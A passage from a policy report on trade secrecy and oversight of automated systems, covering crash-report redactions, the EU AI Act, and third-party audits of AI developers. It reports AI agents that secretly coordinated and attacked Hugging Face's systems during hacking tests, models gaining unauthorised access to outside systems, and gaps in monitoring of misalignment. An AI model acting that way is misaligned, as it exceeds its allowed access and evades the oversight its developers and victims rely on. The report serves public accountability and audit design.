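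NHTSA publishes most of each report, but companies may ask it to keep three fields confidential: the version of the automation software, whether the vehicle was in the conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative of what happened. A company must mark the exact words in the narrative that it considers confidential and send NHTSA's lawyers a justification. NHTSA still receives the full text and can reject the request.

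The 2025 amendment ended the one-day deadline for reporting serious crashes, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains. Companies also no longer have to report Level 2 crashes in which a tow was the only trigger for a report, or collisions in which another vehicle hit an automated one and did no more than $1,000 of damage. In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025), Consumer Reports objected to the lost reports and said the new version did little about companies that underreport. The regulator therefore receives fewer reports, and companies can still withhold the same three confidential fields from the public.

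### Who redacts

Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, last updated in October 2026, compares carmakers' redactions in the Level 2 reports. The robotaxi companies Waymo and Zoox described their own practice in letters to a senator.

| Company and system | Crash narratives redacted |
|---|---|
| Tesla, driver assistance | 99.9% |
| GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota, driver assistance | Almost none |
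| Tesla, robotaxis | All 17 until May 2026, then none of them |
| Waymo and Zoox, robotaxis | None, according to the companies |

Tesla has filed nearly 4,000 driver-assistance reports, about 85% of the industry's total, so its policy alone hides most of the narratives in the database. Its cars probably cover more miles with driver assistance on than any other company's, so the high count does not show that they are more dangerous. NHTSA does not collect the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate.

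Electrek, a trade site that is openly critical of Tesla, has used the published fields to match reports to nine fatal crashes that local news outlets had covered without mentioning driver assistance. In Florida and Arizona, Tesla Model 3s were stopped in a highway lane when other vehicles hit them from behind, and both drivers died. Tesla confirmed in its reports that driver assistance had been engaged, but the public versions do not explain why the cars had stopped. The software may have stopped them by mistake, or because the driver was already unresponsive. The narratives might help people who drive the same model learn which it was.

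In May 2026, Electrek reported that Tesla had refiled its older robotaxi reports with the narratives visible, so the public can now see what had been redacted. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* cites TechCrunch's finding that at least two of the crashes apparently happened while a remote operator was driving. In one, in July 2025, the safety monitor in the car asked for help, and the remote operator took over, sped up, and drove over a curb into a metal fence. A rival could hardly copy anything from that account, but passengers and legislators can learn from it about a risk that had nothing to do with the car's own software.

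In a letter published in June (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026), Democratic senators Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked why NHTSA lets Tesla redact so much when the agency appears to have the power to refuse. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* also objects to the redactions, because narratives help researchers understand how a crash happened. In August 2025, NHTSA separately opened an inquiry into Tesla's reporting to the agency itself, *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025), after receiving Tesla reports of crashes that had happened months earlier.

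### The Argus Leader ruling

US public records law makes it fairly easy for a company to keep business information confidential after giving it to an agency. The law exempts confidential commercial information from release, but from 1974 many courts applied this exemption only if release was likely to cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case that began when the *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received from customers using food stamps. The Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same.

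The Court did not decide whether information loses its protection if the government gives no such assurance. NHTSA relies on that open question. In its order, the agency cites the ruling, declares that most fields contain nothing confidential, and warns companies that it will publish them. A regulator can therefore protect public access by stating its disclosure terms before companies file, much as the 1984 Monsanto decision on pesticide data suggested.

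For the three remaining fields, the ruling favours companies. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) covers further data that NHTSA had requested on eight crashes. It uses the Court's language, saying that Tesla customarily keeps such material private, and argues that release would harm Tesla competitively by revealing what its software can do, what data its cars record, and how it investigates incidents. This is plausible for engineering files but much less so for a few sentences about what a car hit. Tesla released its robotaxi narratives two months later, which weakens the case for withholding its other narratives.

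A 2016 amendment to the records law also allows an agency to withhold records only if it foresees harm to an interest the exemption protects. A company's habit of keeping information secret should therefore not be enough to justify withholding it, though courts have disagreed about what counts as harm to a business.

### What companies told Senator Markey

Robotaxis and driverless trucks sometimes ask a person in a remote centre for help, for example when roadworks block a lane. In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey sent seven companies 14 questions about this. A letter from one senator has no legal force, so the replies show what companies disclose voluntarily. According to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), none would say how often its vehicles get help.

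| Company | Reply on the frequency of remote help |
|---|---|
| Aurora | The frequency "varies"; offered a private briefing on sensitive details |
| May Mobility | Confidential business information, and the numbers could mislead |
| Motional | No rate, but one category of request fell from about 90% of the total in 2022 to 6% |
| Nuro | No figure; cited security, privacy and proprietary information |
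| Tesla | Skipped the question and cited trade secrets in general terms |
| Waymo | Confidential business information and trade secrets |
| Zoox | No figure, but explained when its vehicles ask for help |

Waymo argued that the raw number of requests is not material to understanding its system's performance, because the vehicle usually resolves its own question before anyone answers. It also argued that the data would give competitors "deep insights" into its engineering progress. These arguments are in tension, since if competitors could learn about Waymo's progress from the number, regulators should be able to learn something from it too. A raw count might still mislead people who did not know that most requests go unanswered, but Waymo could have reported the share of requests that led to human advice.

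The companies did disclose a good deal about their staff and safeguards. Aurora (2026) wrote that its remote specialists can advise a truck but cannot drive it, and most of the others said much the same. Tesla was the exception, saying that remote operators could drive its cars at up to 10 miles an hour as a last resort. Waymo classed its ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential, yet it reported in its letter that it had about 70 agents on duty at a time and more than 3,000 vehicles. That is roughly one agent for every 43 vehicles, though some of the fleet will be parked at any moment.

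Markey also asked about crashes and near misses to which remote assistance had contributed. Tesla did not answer this question in its March 2026 reply, although both crashes with a remote driver had already happened. NHTSA had Tesla's reports of them, but the public versions were still redacted. Waymo declined to answer, citing confidentiality. Federal crash investigators later reported that a Waymo vehicle had illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote worker gave it incorrect information. Confidentiality thus hid the incidents that would have tested the companies' assurance that their vehicles ignore dangerous advice.

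### Articles 13, 14 and 78 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act entitles operators, which it calls deployers, to much of the information overseers need. It applies strict duties to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Article 13 requires vendors to make these systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it properly. Vendors must also provide instructions covering the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances that could make it dangerous, its maintenance, and how to collect and interpret its logs.

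Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system while it runs. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, spot anomalies, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. They must also be aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much. The drone experiments give some reason to doubt that awareness and better explanations will be enough.

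Article 13 of the EU AI Act does not require vendors to give deployers source code. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) interprets the article broadly, as a duty to let users, regulators and auditors understand a system's decision-making logic. A vendor could read it more narrowly and describe what the outputs mean without explaining how the system reaches them.

Article 78 requires authorities, and everyone else who applies the Act, to protect the trade secrets they receive, including source code. Authorities may request only what they strictly need to assess risk and enforce the rules, and must delete it once they no longer need it. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) compares the material that various laws make available. For high-risk systems, it lists documentation as standard, and the model and its training data as available on request or in some cases. The Act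 gives the inspection powers to authorities, and deployers have to rely on the instructions.

The confidentiality rule in Article 78 has applied since August 2025. The duties to inform operators, in Articles 13 and 14, were due to apply to most high-risk systems a year later, but an amending regulation that entered into force on July 27, 2026 postponed them, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems, which include recruitment and credit tools. For systems built into regulated products, the date is August 2, 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says one aim was to give companies the technical standards before the duties begin. Because the two articles don't yet apply to most high-risk systems, nobody can measure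 whether they help operators.

The EU AI Act's requirements will not directly cover most of the machines that have caused the worst disputes over secrecy. The Act exempts military systems and leaves aircraft, trains and cars to their own safety laws, which EU lawmakers must update to take its requirements into account. It also covers only software that infers how to produce its outputs, so simple programmed rules like the date test in the Polish trains would probably fall outside it.

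Vendors can also lack information about their own products. A company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's language model must prove that the tool complies, but the Act entitles it only to fairly general documentation of the model, subject to protection of the model developer's trade secrets. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) argues that the EU's code of practice for model developers does not close this gap. If the vendor never learns of a limitation, it cannot tell the employers who use its tool.

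### Access modelled on medicines

Spina Alì and Yu (2021) argued in *Artificial Intelligence between Transparency and Secrecy* that the draft Act favoured secrecy too much. It made vendors' files confidential by default and opened them only to public authorities. Yet outside researchers had found many of the best-known faults in AI systems, such as bias in programs that predict reoffending. The final Act kept this basic arrangement, although it added a short description of each system's operating logic to a public register.

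Their alternative borrows from the European Medicines Agency, which publishes clinical trial reports from drug companies. Anyone can view these reports on screen after a simple registration, and people who prove their identity can download them for non-commercial use. The agency does not treat trial results as confidential in themselves. A company that wants to withhold a passage must object and show that publication could harm its commercial interests.

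A researcher who suspected a credit-scoring model of bias could use a similar scheme to request the model's test results and a random sample of its training data. The vendor could redact details that would help a competitor, and the authority could delay release for perhaps a year. The researcher would sign a confidentiality agreement and might have to post a deposit against leaks. Spina Alì and Yu argue that such a scheme would respect proportionality, the principle that a law should restrict rights no more than its purpose requires.

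The comparison with medicines works better for test results than for models. Drug companies can publish trial data partly because patents and periods of exclusive use still keep rivals out, but publishing a model's weights would give rivals the working product. The scheme also serves researchers more than operators. Operators need usable instructions before they switch a system on and cannot wait a year for a redacted file.

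### California's and New York's frontier AI laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers the most powerful general AI models. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, protect their model weights and respond to incidents. With each new model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The report must include the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them, which is the part most useful to operators.

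Developers may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted versions for five years. An explained redaction is better than an unexplained blank in a crash report, because readers can at least judge whether the reason makes sense.

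The public can read what a developer promises to do but not its reports of particular failures. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law, although the office must publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027.

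New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and lets them redact trade secrets, but it gives them only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Neither law requires anyone to publish source code or weights.

### Source code clauses in trade agreements

A government that required every vendor to disclose its source code could breach its trade commitments. The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement, in force since 2020, bars each country from demanding source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition for importing, selling or using software owned by a company from another member country. Supporters say such clauses stop governments from using safety checks as a pretext to pass foreign code to local rivals.

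The agreement makes an exception for regulators and courts that need the code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case, provided they guard against leaks. If an American robotaxi crashed in Mexico, Mexican investigators could probably demand its code, but Mexico probably could not require every American robotaxi company to file its code before selling there, unless routine approval counts as a specific examination. Regulators may therefore need some reason for suspicion before they can see the code, which is a problem when a fault is visible only there.

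Other agreements set different limits on source code protection. The CPTPP, a trade pact among Pacific countries and Britain, protects only mass-market software and excludes software used for critical infrastructure. Both agreements leave out government purchasing, so an army or a public railway can still require access to source code as a condition of a contract. In 2023 the United States withdrew its support for source code clauses in talks at the World Trade Organization, saying it needed room to regulate technology at home.

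The clauses hardly affect the disclosures that would help operators most. A government can still require a manual, a stop control and usable logs, though a vendor might object if the manual had to describe its algorithm step by step. It is less clear whether model weights count as source code, because no one wrote them or can read them as a program.

### Whether filing with the regulator is enough

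Vendors argue that a confidential report to the regulator protects the public without helping competitors. The regulator has the staff to interpret the details and the power to order a recall, and companies may report more frankly if they trust it to keep their secrets. Waymo told Senator Markey that certain data was not appropriate for a potentially public letter "without legal assurance of proper protections". Tesla offered to discuss other ways to address his concerns.

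The crash reports give this argument some support. Despite public redactions, NHTSA (2026) was able to use narratives and damage data to classify 1,493 crashes of automated vehicles between July 2021 and June 2025. Its analysts sorted the crashes by type, by what the vehicle was doing beforehand, and by whether a safety driver was present.

But a regulator may miss something or receive a false account, as happened when Cruise omitted from its federal report that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Outsiders can help catch such omissions if they can see enough of what companies report. Electrek noticed from news coverage that a fatal crash in Vineland, New Jersey, was missing from the federal data, and the crash appeared in the next release. The delay may have been routine, but without published reports nobody outside NHTSA could have checked whether the crash was in the data.

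Confidential filing helps operators least. A Tesla's owner has to take over when driver assistance fails, but a narrative in NHTSA's files does not warn the owner about a known failure unless the agency acts on it. The 2020 US aviation law serves operators better because it covers pilots' manuals as well as reports to the FAA. Under the AI Act, deployers are due to receive similar disclosures from December 2027.

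Vendors have a reasonable case for sharing engineering files, and perhaps some performance metrics, only with the regulator, but a poor case for redacting whole crash narratives. NHTSA instructs companies to keep their confidentiality claims narrow, and Waymo provides more than 400,000 paid trips a week even though every competitor can read its narratives.

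## Third-party audits under confidentiality

A regulator that receives a vendor's secrets may lack the staff to study them, and everyone else has to trust both the regulator and the vendor. In a third-party audit, someone who is neither vendor nor operator examines a system against stated criteria. The auditor sees the secret material, keeps it confidential and publishes conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies already share secrets in confidence with financial auditors, possible buyers and the security testers they hire to attack their networks.

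### Ways to show a secret without spreading it

| Method | How it protects the vendor | What the auditor cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Non-disclosure agreement | The vendor can sue over a leak | Whether the vendor handed over everything relevant |
| Supervised room | Code and documents stay on an isolated computer | How the system behaves in use, if the room holds only its code |
| Restricted interface | The auditor sends queries while the weights stay on the vendor's servers | Whether customers get the same model that answered |
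| Secure computing environment | Special hardware runs an agreed test and releases only the result | Anything the agreed test does not measure |
| Cryptographic proof | The proof reveals only that a stated model gave stated outputs | Whether the test was a good one |

A non-disclosure agreement should let the auditor report a dangerous fault to a regulator without the vendor's consent.

Restricted interfaces protect a vendor's model less than they seem to. Goyal and colleagues note that people have used ordinary query access to work out a model's characteristics, extract its training data and train imitations of it. A vendor can reduce this risk by limiting the number of queries, but a fairness auditor may need many queries to get an accurate result.

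Vendors can also combine methods. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some material only to part of the audit team, on site and under a strict agreement, and having an AI system summarise or analyse material too sensitive to share at all. The auditor would then have to trust its output, which is hard if the vendor also built the system.

### A secure test step by step

Suppose a port wants an independent check on the model that steers its driverless trucks. The auditor has 5,000 recorded scenes in which a truck should brake for a person, but will not show them to the vendor, who could train the model to pass them. The vendor will not show anyone the model's weights. A secure computing environment can keep both the scenes and the weights confidential.

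1. The vendor publishes a cryptographic commitment, here a string computed from the model's weights. Changing even one weight would change it.
2. The auditor writes a program that runs the scenes through the model and counts the failures. The vendor reads the program to make sure that it will not copy out the weights.
3. They load the program into an enclave, a sealed part of a processor that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The processor signs a statement of exactly which program it has loaded.
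4. Both sides check the statement. The vendor then sends the weights and the auditor sends the scenes, each encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
5. The program recomputes the string from the weights and stops if it does not match the published one.
6. The program runs the test and releases a signed result, such as "12 failures in 5,000 scenes", together with the string that identifies the model.

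Limiting the size of each result makes stealing the model impractical. A model with 10 billion two-byte weights takes up 20 gigabytes. If the enclave releases at most one kilobyte per test, extracting the whole model would take 20 million tests. A short secret, such as a single braking threshold, would still fit in one result, so the vendor reads the program before it runs.

The port still does not know whether its trucks run the model the auditor tested. To find out, it would need each truck's computer to produce the same string in a way the vendor could not fake. Any update to the weights also changes the string, so the port would have to decide which updates call for a new test. An auditor who notices something odd in the 12 failures cannot explore it freely, because the vendor must approve every new program.

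Both sides also have to trust the processor's manufacturer. Security researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from enclaves, and someone who stole a processor's signing key could fake a result.

A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this dependence on hardware, but producing one takes much more computation than running the model. In the simplest version, the vendor runs the test itself and sees the test scenes, so the auditor can safely use them only once.

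### The inquiry into the Hugging Face breach

AI companies have so far relied mostly on agreements, visits and redaction to protect confidential information during third-party audits. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were meant to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the main model involved was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.

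OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. It also invited two research groups, METR (a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models) and Redwood Research, to assess the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms.

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| People and time | Three researchers, six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits |
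| Scope | Seven agreed questions about the models, their instructions, actions and reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and the effect of the hacking test |
| Excluded | The effectiveness of safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes |
| Main model | No queries |
| Data | About 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board, with more available only on request |
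| Publication | OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms |
| Payment | No fee, but about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models |

The first visit was scheduled for two days. OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The researchers pointed out gaps in the data, and OpenAI invited them back twice. By the last visit they had another set of 1,196 transcripts, which overlapped with the first set and came from a simple search for agents that had used the message board.

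The researchers then tested whether their set of agents was complete by picking 100 messages at random from the board and checking whether the set included the agents that had written them. From this they estimated that the set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Other auditors could use the same method, since it is harder for a vendor to leave something out of two separate records without creating a mismatch. But both records came from OpenAI, and the researchers could not search its infrastructure themselves.

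The researchers' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations in the public version, citing intellectual property, so the researchers paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some figures, including details about the length of the transcripts. METR states that, apart from the marked redactions, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

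OpenAI gave a different reason for not allowing queries to the main model. It said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. That is a sensible precaution with a model that has just led an attack, but it kept the outside researchers from testing how the model would behave under other conditions.

Trade secrecy hardly explains why some questions were excluded, because the researchers could have assessed OpenAI's planned fixes under the same right of redaction. A six-day inquiry needed a narrow scope, but the public was left with only OpenAI's account of why its safeguards had failed, alongside an independent account of what the agents did. Greenblatt (2026) explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication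 and that checking its claims was outside their scope.

The researchers also had far too much text to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had carried out roughly 5% of the activity under investigation. METR calls such agents "often-unreliable" and expects that they made errors nobody caught. The free credits come to about $300 per transcript. An auditor without them would have to raise the money elsewhere or read much less.

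No law required OpenAI to admit outside investigators. According to Goyal and colleagues, the breach did not trigger California's reporting rule, which covers a narrow set of incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk. The researchers knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and they acknowledge that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Inspectors with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about this, because their access would not depend on an invitation.

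### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR read unredacted versions of Anthropic's risk reports for both its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). This access let the reviewers assess the argument and also judge whether the redactions were justified, which readers of the public version could not do on their own. In the 2025 review, METR found the redactions justified on balance.

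The next review was less reassuring. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report that rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) as low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

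Some of the examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The redactions therefore made the company look safer than the full report did. Anthropic may have had a good reason for them, since examples of what monitoring misses could help someone evade it. The public cannot tell whether that was the reason, but the reviewers at least warned readers that the published evidence was too favourable.

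Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, and it did neither. However, the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could not look for failures that the company had not written down.

Preparing for outside scrutiny can itself reveal such failures. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents, found by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, while assembling transcripts for METR in August, the company noticed a set the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident. A wider search that started with 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

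### Employee-like access

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR staff would get access similar to an employee's. The company says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can no longer veto what they publish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can still require some redactions.

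A vendor's right to redact an audit report can matter as much as a veto. From August to October 2026, a METR team spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The team saw internal performance data, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

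Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence behind them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a clear case of commercial secrecy limiting what the public can learn from an audit. Anthropic may also have been concerned about safety, since it has argued that the whole industry should slow down. Outsiders cannot separate the two motives, because information that would help a rival earn money would also help it build more powerful models.

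METR negotiated the right to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much they are taking on trust, though they cannot check whether METR interpreted the hidden evidence correctly. That matters because METR acknowledges that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

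METR partly disagreed with Anthropic even though the company had given it access. Anthropic's August report had concluded that the risk from automated research was low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed about catastrophic risk but thought that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

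### Independence, money and leaks

Critics doubt that an auditor can be independent when the company controls the auditor's access. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks such conflicts would probably force METR to withdraw under the rules for financial auditors.

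Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges's point about authority is the strongest objection to that comparison, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. The charge that METR is too close to Anthropic is harder to assess. METR's published disagreements with Anthropic count against it, but readers cannot know what a more distant auditor would have written from the same evidence.

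METR does not charge companies for these assessments. METR reported on its website in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it should be able to do without fees. Other arrangements involve larger sums and closer business ties. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that it and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it may have an interest in reassuring them about the models it recommends. Anthropic lists financial independence among the things evaluators need, and it acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation or what evaluators should be allowed to see.

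Leaks are a reasonable worry too. In 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to query public models, and later probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but a small nonprofit that holds secrets from several AI companies is still an attractive target. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part. Making auditors work on the vendor's equipment reduces the risk of leaks, though it may let the vendor see what they are looking at.

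### Findings that outsiders can check

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three researchers in the OpenAI inquiry, wants auditors to publish much more of their evidence. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside scientists should have to trust an evaluator not to lie, but not trust its judgement on difficult questions. If they can read the evidence, they can form their own view and notice which evaluators are incompetent or too friendly to the companies.

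Cotra also wants competitors to learn enough about each other's safety methods to copy them. This conflicts with trade secrecy in principle, because a method that rivals can copy is no longer secret. The conflict is probably smaller for a technique that catches misbehaving models than for data on how fast a company's research is progressing. A vendor could disclose the technique without revealing the data, unless the evidence for both comes from the same transcripts.

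Even the report on the Hugging Face attack did not fully meet this standard, as Cotra acknowledges. The researchers described their methods in an appendix but did not publish their prompts or code.

She has a more basic objection to the word "audit". She thinks companies' current claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify, and scientists have no settled way to measure the risk. Without agreed criteria, an outsider can investigate a company but cannot properly certify it. Aviation has a clearer standard, since engineers can check a flight-control system against a required failure rate.

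### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose that each frontier AI audit state one of four AI Assurance Levels, so that readers know how much confidence it deserves. They define a frontier AI audit as rigorous outside verification of a leading developer's safety and security claims, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. Auditors would also compare the company's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

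| Level | Access and reliance on the company | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess a particular system | The best of current practice, recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| 2 | Auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and assess risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
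| 3 | Auditors take still less on trust and examine the full range of relevant systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Auditors have enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Auditors would get more access as the level and scope of the audit increased. They could examine a model's internals and training process, review records of the company's computing use and management decisions, and interview staff. Unlike a test of public products, an audit of the whole company would cover models used only internally, such as the prototype in the Hugging Face attack.

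By these standards, the OpenAI inquiry probably comes closest to level 1. The researchers saw unusually detailed records of the agents' actions, but they depended on OpenAI to supply those records and did not examine its wider safety practices. The embedded METR team is closer to level 2. Brundage and colleagues graded neither, since both came after their paper.

Secure computing would be more useful at level 4 than at level 1, where an auditor can accept the company's word that it supplied the right model. An auditor at level 4 needs proof, such as the published string and signed result in the port example. A cryptographic check would still not detect deception in staff interviews or in the choice of records, so secure hardware alone could not reach level 4.

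A published audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because companies keep changing their models. Brundage and colleagues want each audit to list its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. They would combine periodic reviews with automated monitoring and extra reviews after major releases or incidents. This may be the most useful part of the plan for operators, who might otherwise rely on an out-of-date certificate after a system has changed.

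Brundage and colleagues call for disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and standard contract terms so that a company cannot shop for a lenient auditor. They also want a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit US public companies. These measures would reduce the pressure on auditors who take money from the companies they examine, but would not remove it, and they see a need to develop other ways of paying auditors.

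Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations, including METR, that assess or insure AI systems and could benefit if audits became standard. This interest does not weaken their argument that the public alone cannot judge confidential evidence. More caution is needed about their confidence that the number of auditors can grow quickly without a loss of quality, because few people have the skills and AI companies compete to hire them.

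### Legal duties and voluntary promises

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect and evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (The Next Web, 2026).

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand access through an interface or other technical means, including source code, and appoint independent experts to do the work. The Commission may use this power when the documents it has requested are not enough to determine whether a provider complies, or when it needs to investigate a large-scale risk. The Act's confidentiality rules protect what the inspectors learn.

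This power is much firmer than an invitation, because a provider that refuses can be fined. But the Act exempts research and testing on models before they go on the market. A provider could argue that the exemption includes an internal prototype, so the power may not cover the kind of model that led the attack on Hugging Face. The Commission also decides how much to publish, and operators may learn little from an inspection unless it leads to a warning or a restriction.

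A law signed in July 2026 makes Illinois the first US state to require large frontier developers to hire independent auditors every year, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The audits will give the public a yearly comparison of what companies promise and what they do. But a yearly audit is too infrequent for models that change every few weeks, unless auditors also return after major changes. The audits could still be shallow if auditors have to negotiate with each developer over what they may see.

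The earliest deadline comes from a voluntary agreement. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. The agreement implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies signed in September. Anthropic describes the accord as a pledge to "partner with independent external auditors or evaluators". That wording doesn't guarantee auditors any particular access, and a company could satisfy it by hiring a firm to test its public products. The companies must also choose their auditors a month before minimum standards for their internal controls are due.

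These measures all concern developers of advanced AI, so they give no new right of inspection to a railway with a locked train or an airline with an unexplained flight-control function. A public buyer can write such a right into its purchase contract, and Brundage and colleagues recommend doing so for AI in high-stakes areas such as health and defence. The contract would need to specify what the auditor can access, which records the vendor must keep and which findings operators will receive.

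## Safety case review of proprietary systems

In a safety case, the company that wants to sell or run a system has to show that the system is safe enough, and a reviewer decides whether the evidence supports the company's argument. The vendor can keep its design secret from everyone except the reviewer, and missing evidence counts against approval. By contrast, an auditor usually has to work out what is wrong with a system from records that the vendor controls, and the defendants who asked for TrueAllele's code had to prove that they needed to see it.

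### A driverless shuttle

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this shuttle is safe enough to carry visitors around a hospital campus". Its authors divide the claim into smaller ones until they can support each with evidence. They also give an argument for why that evidence is enough.

Suppose the shuttle travels at up to 15 miles an hour, or 6.7 metres a second. One of the smaller claims is that it will stop before it hits a person standing in its path. The supporting argument is that it detects people from further away than its stopping distance. The software takes half a second to react, during which the shuttle covers 3.4 metres. Braking takes another 7.5 metres, so the shuttle needs about 11 metres to stop. In trials, the sensors detected every test dummy from at least 25 metres in clear weather, but from only 9 metres in thick fog.

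The claim therefore fails in fog. The vendor could limit the shuttle to 10 miles an hour in fog, which cuts the stopping distance to less than 6 metres. A good reviewer would then look for other conditions in which the argument fails, such as wet leaves on the road or a child much shorter than the dummies.

| Part of the case | Public | Operator | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim, route and speed limits | Full | Full | Full |
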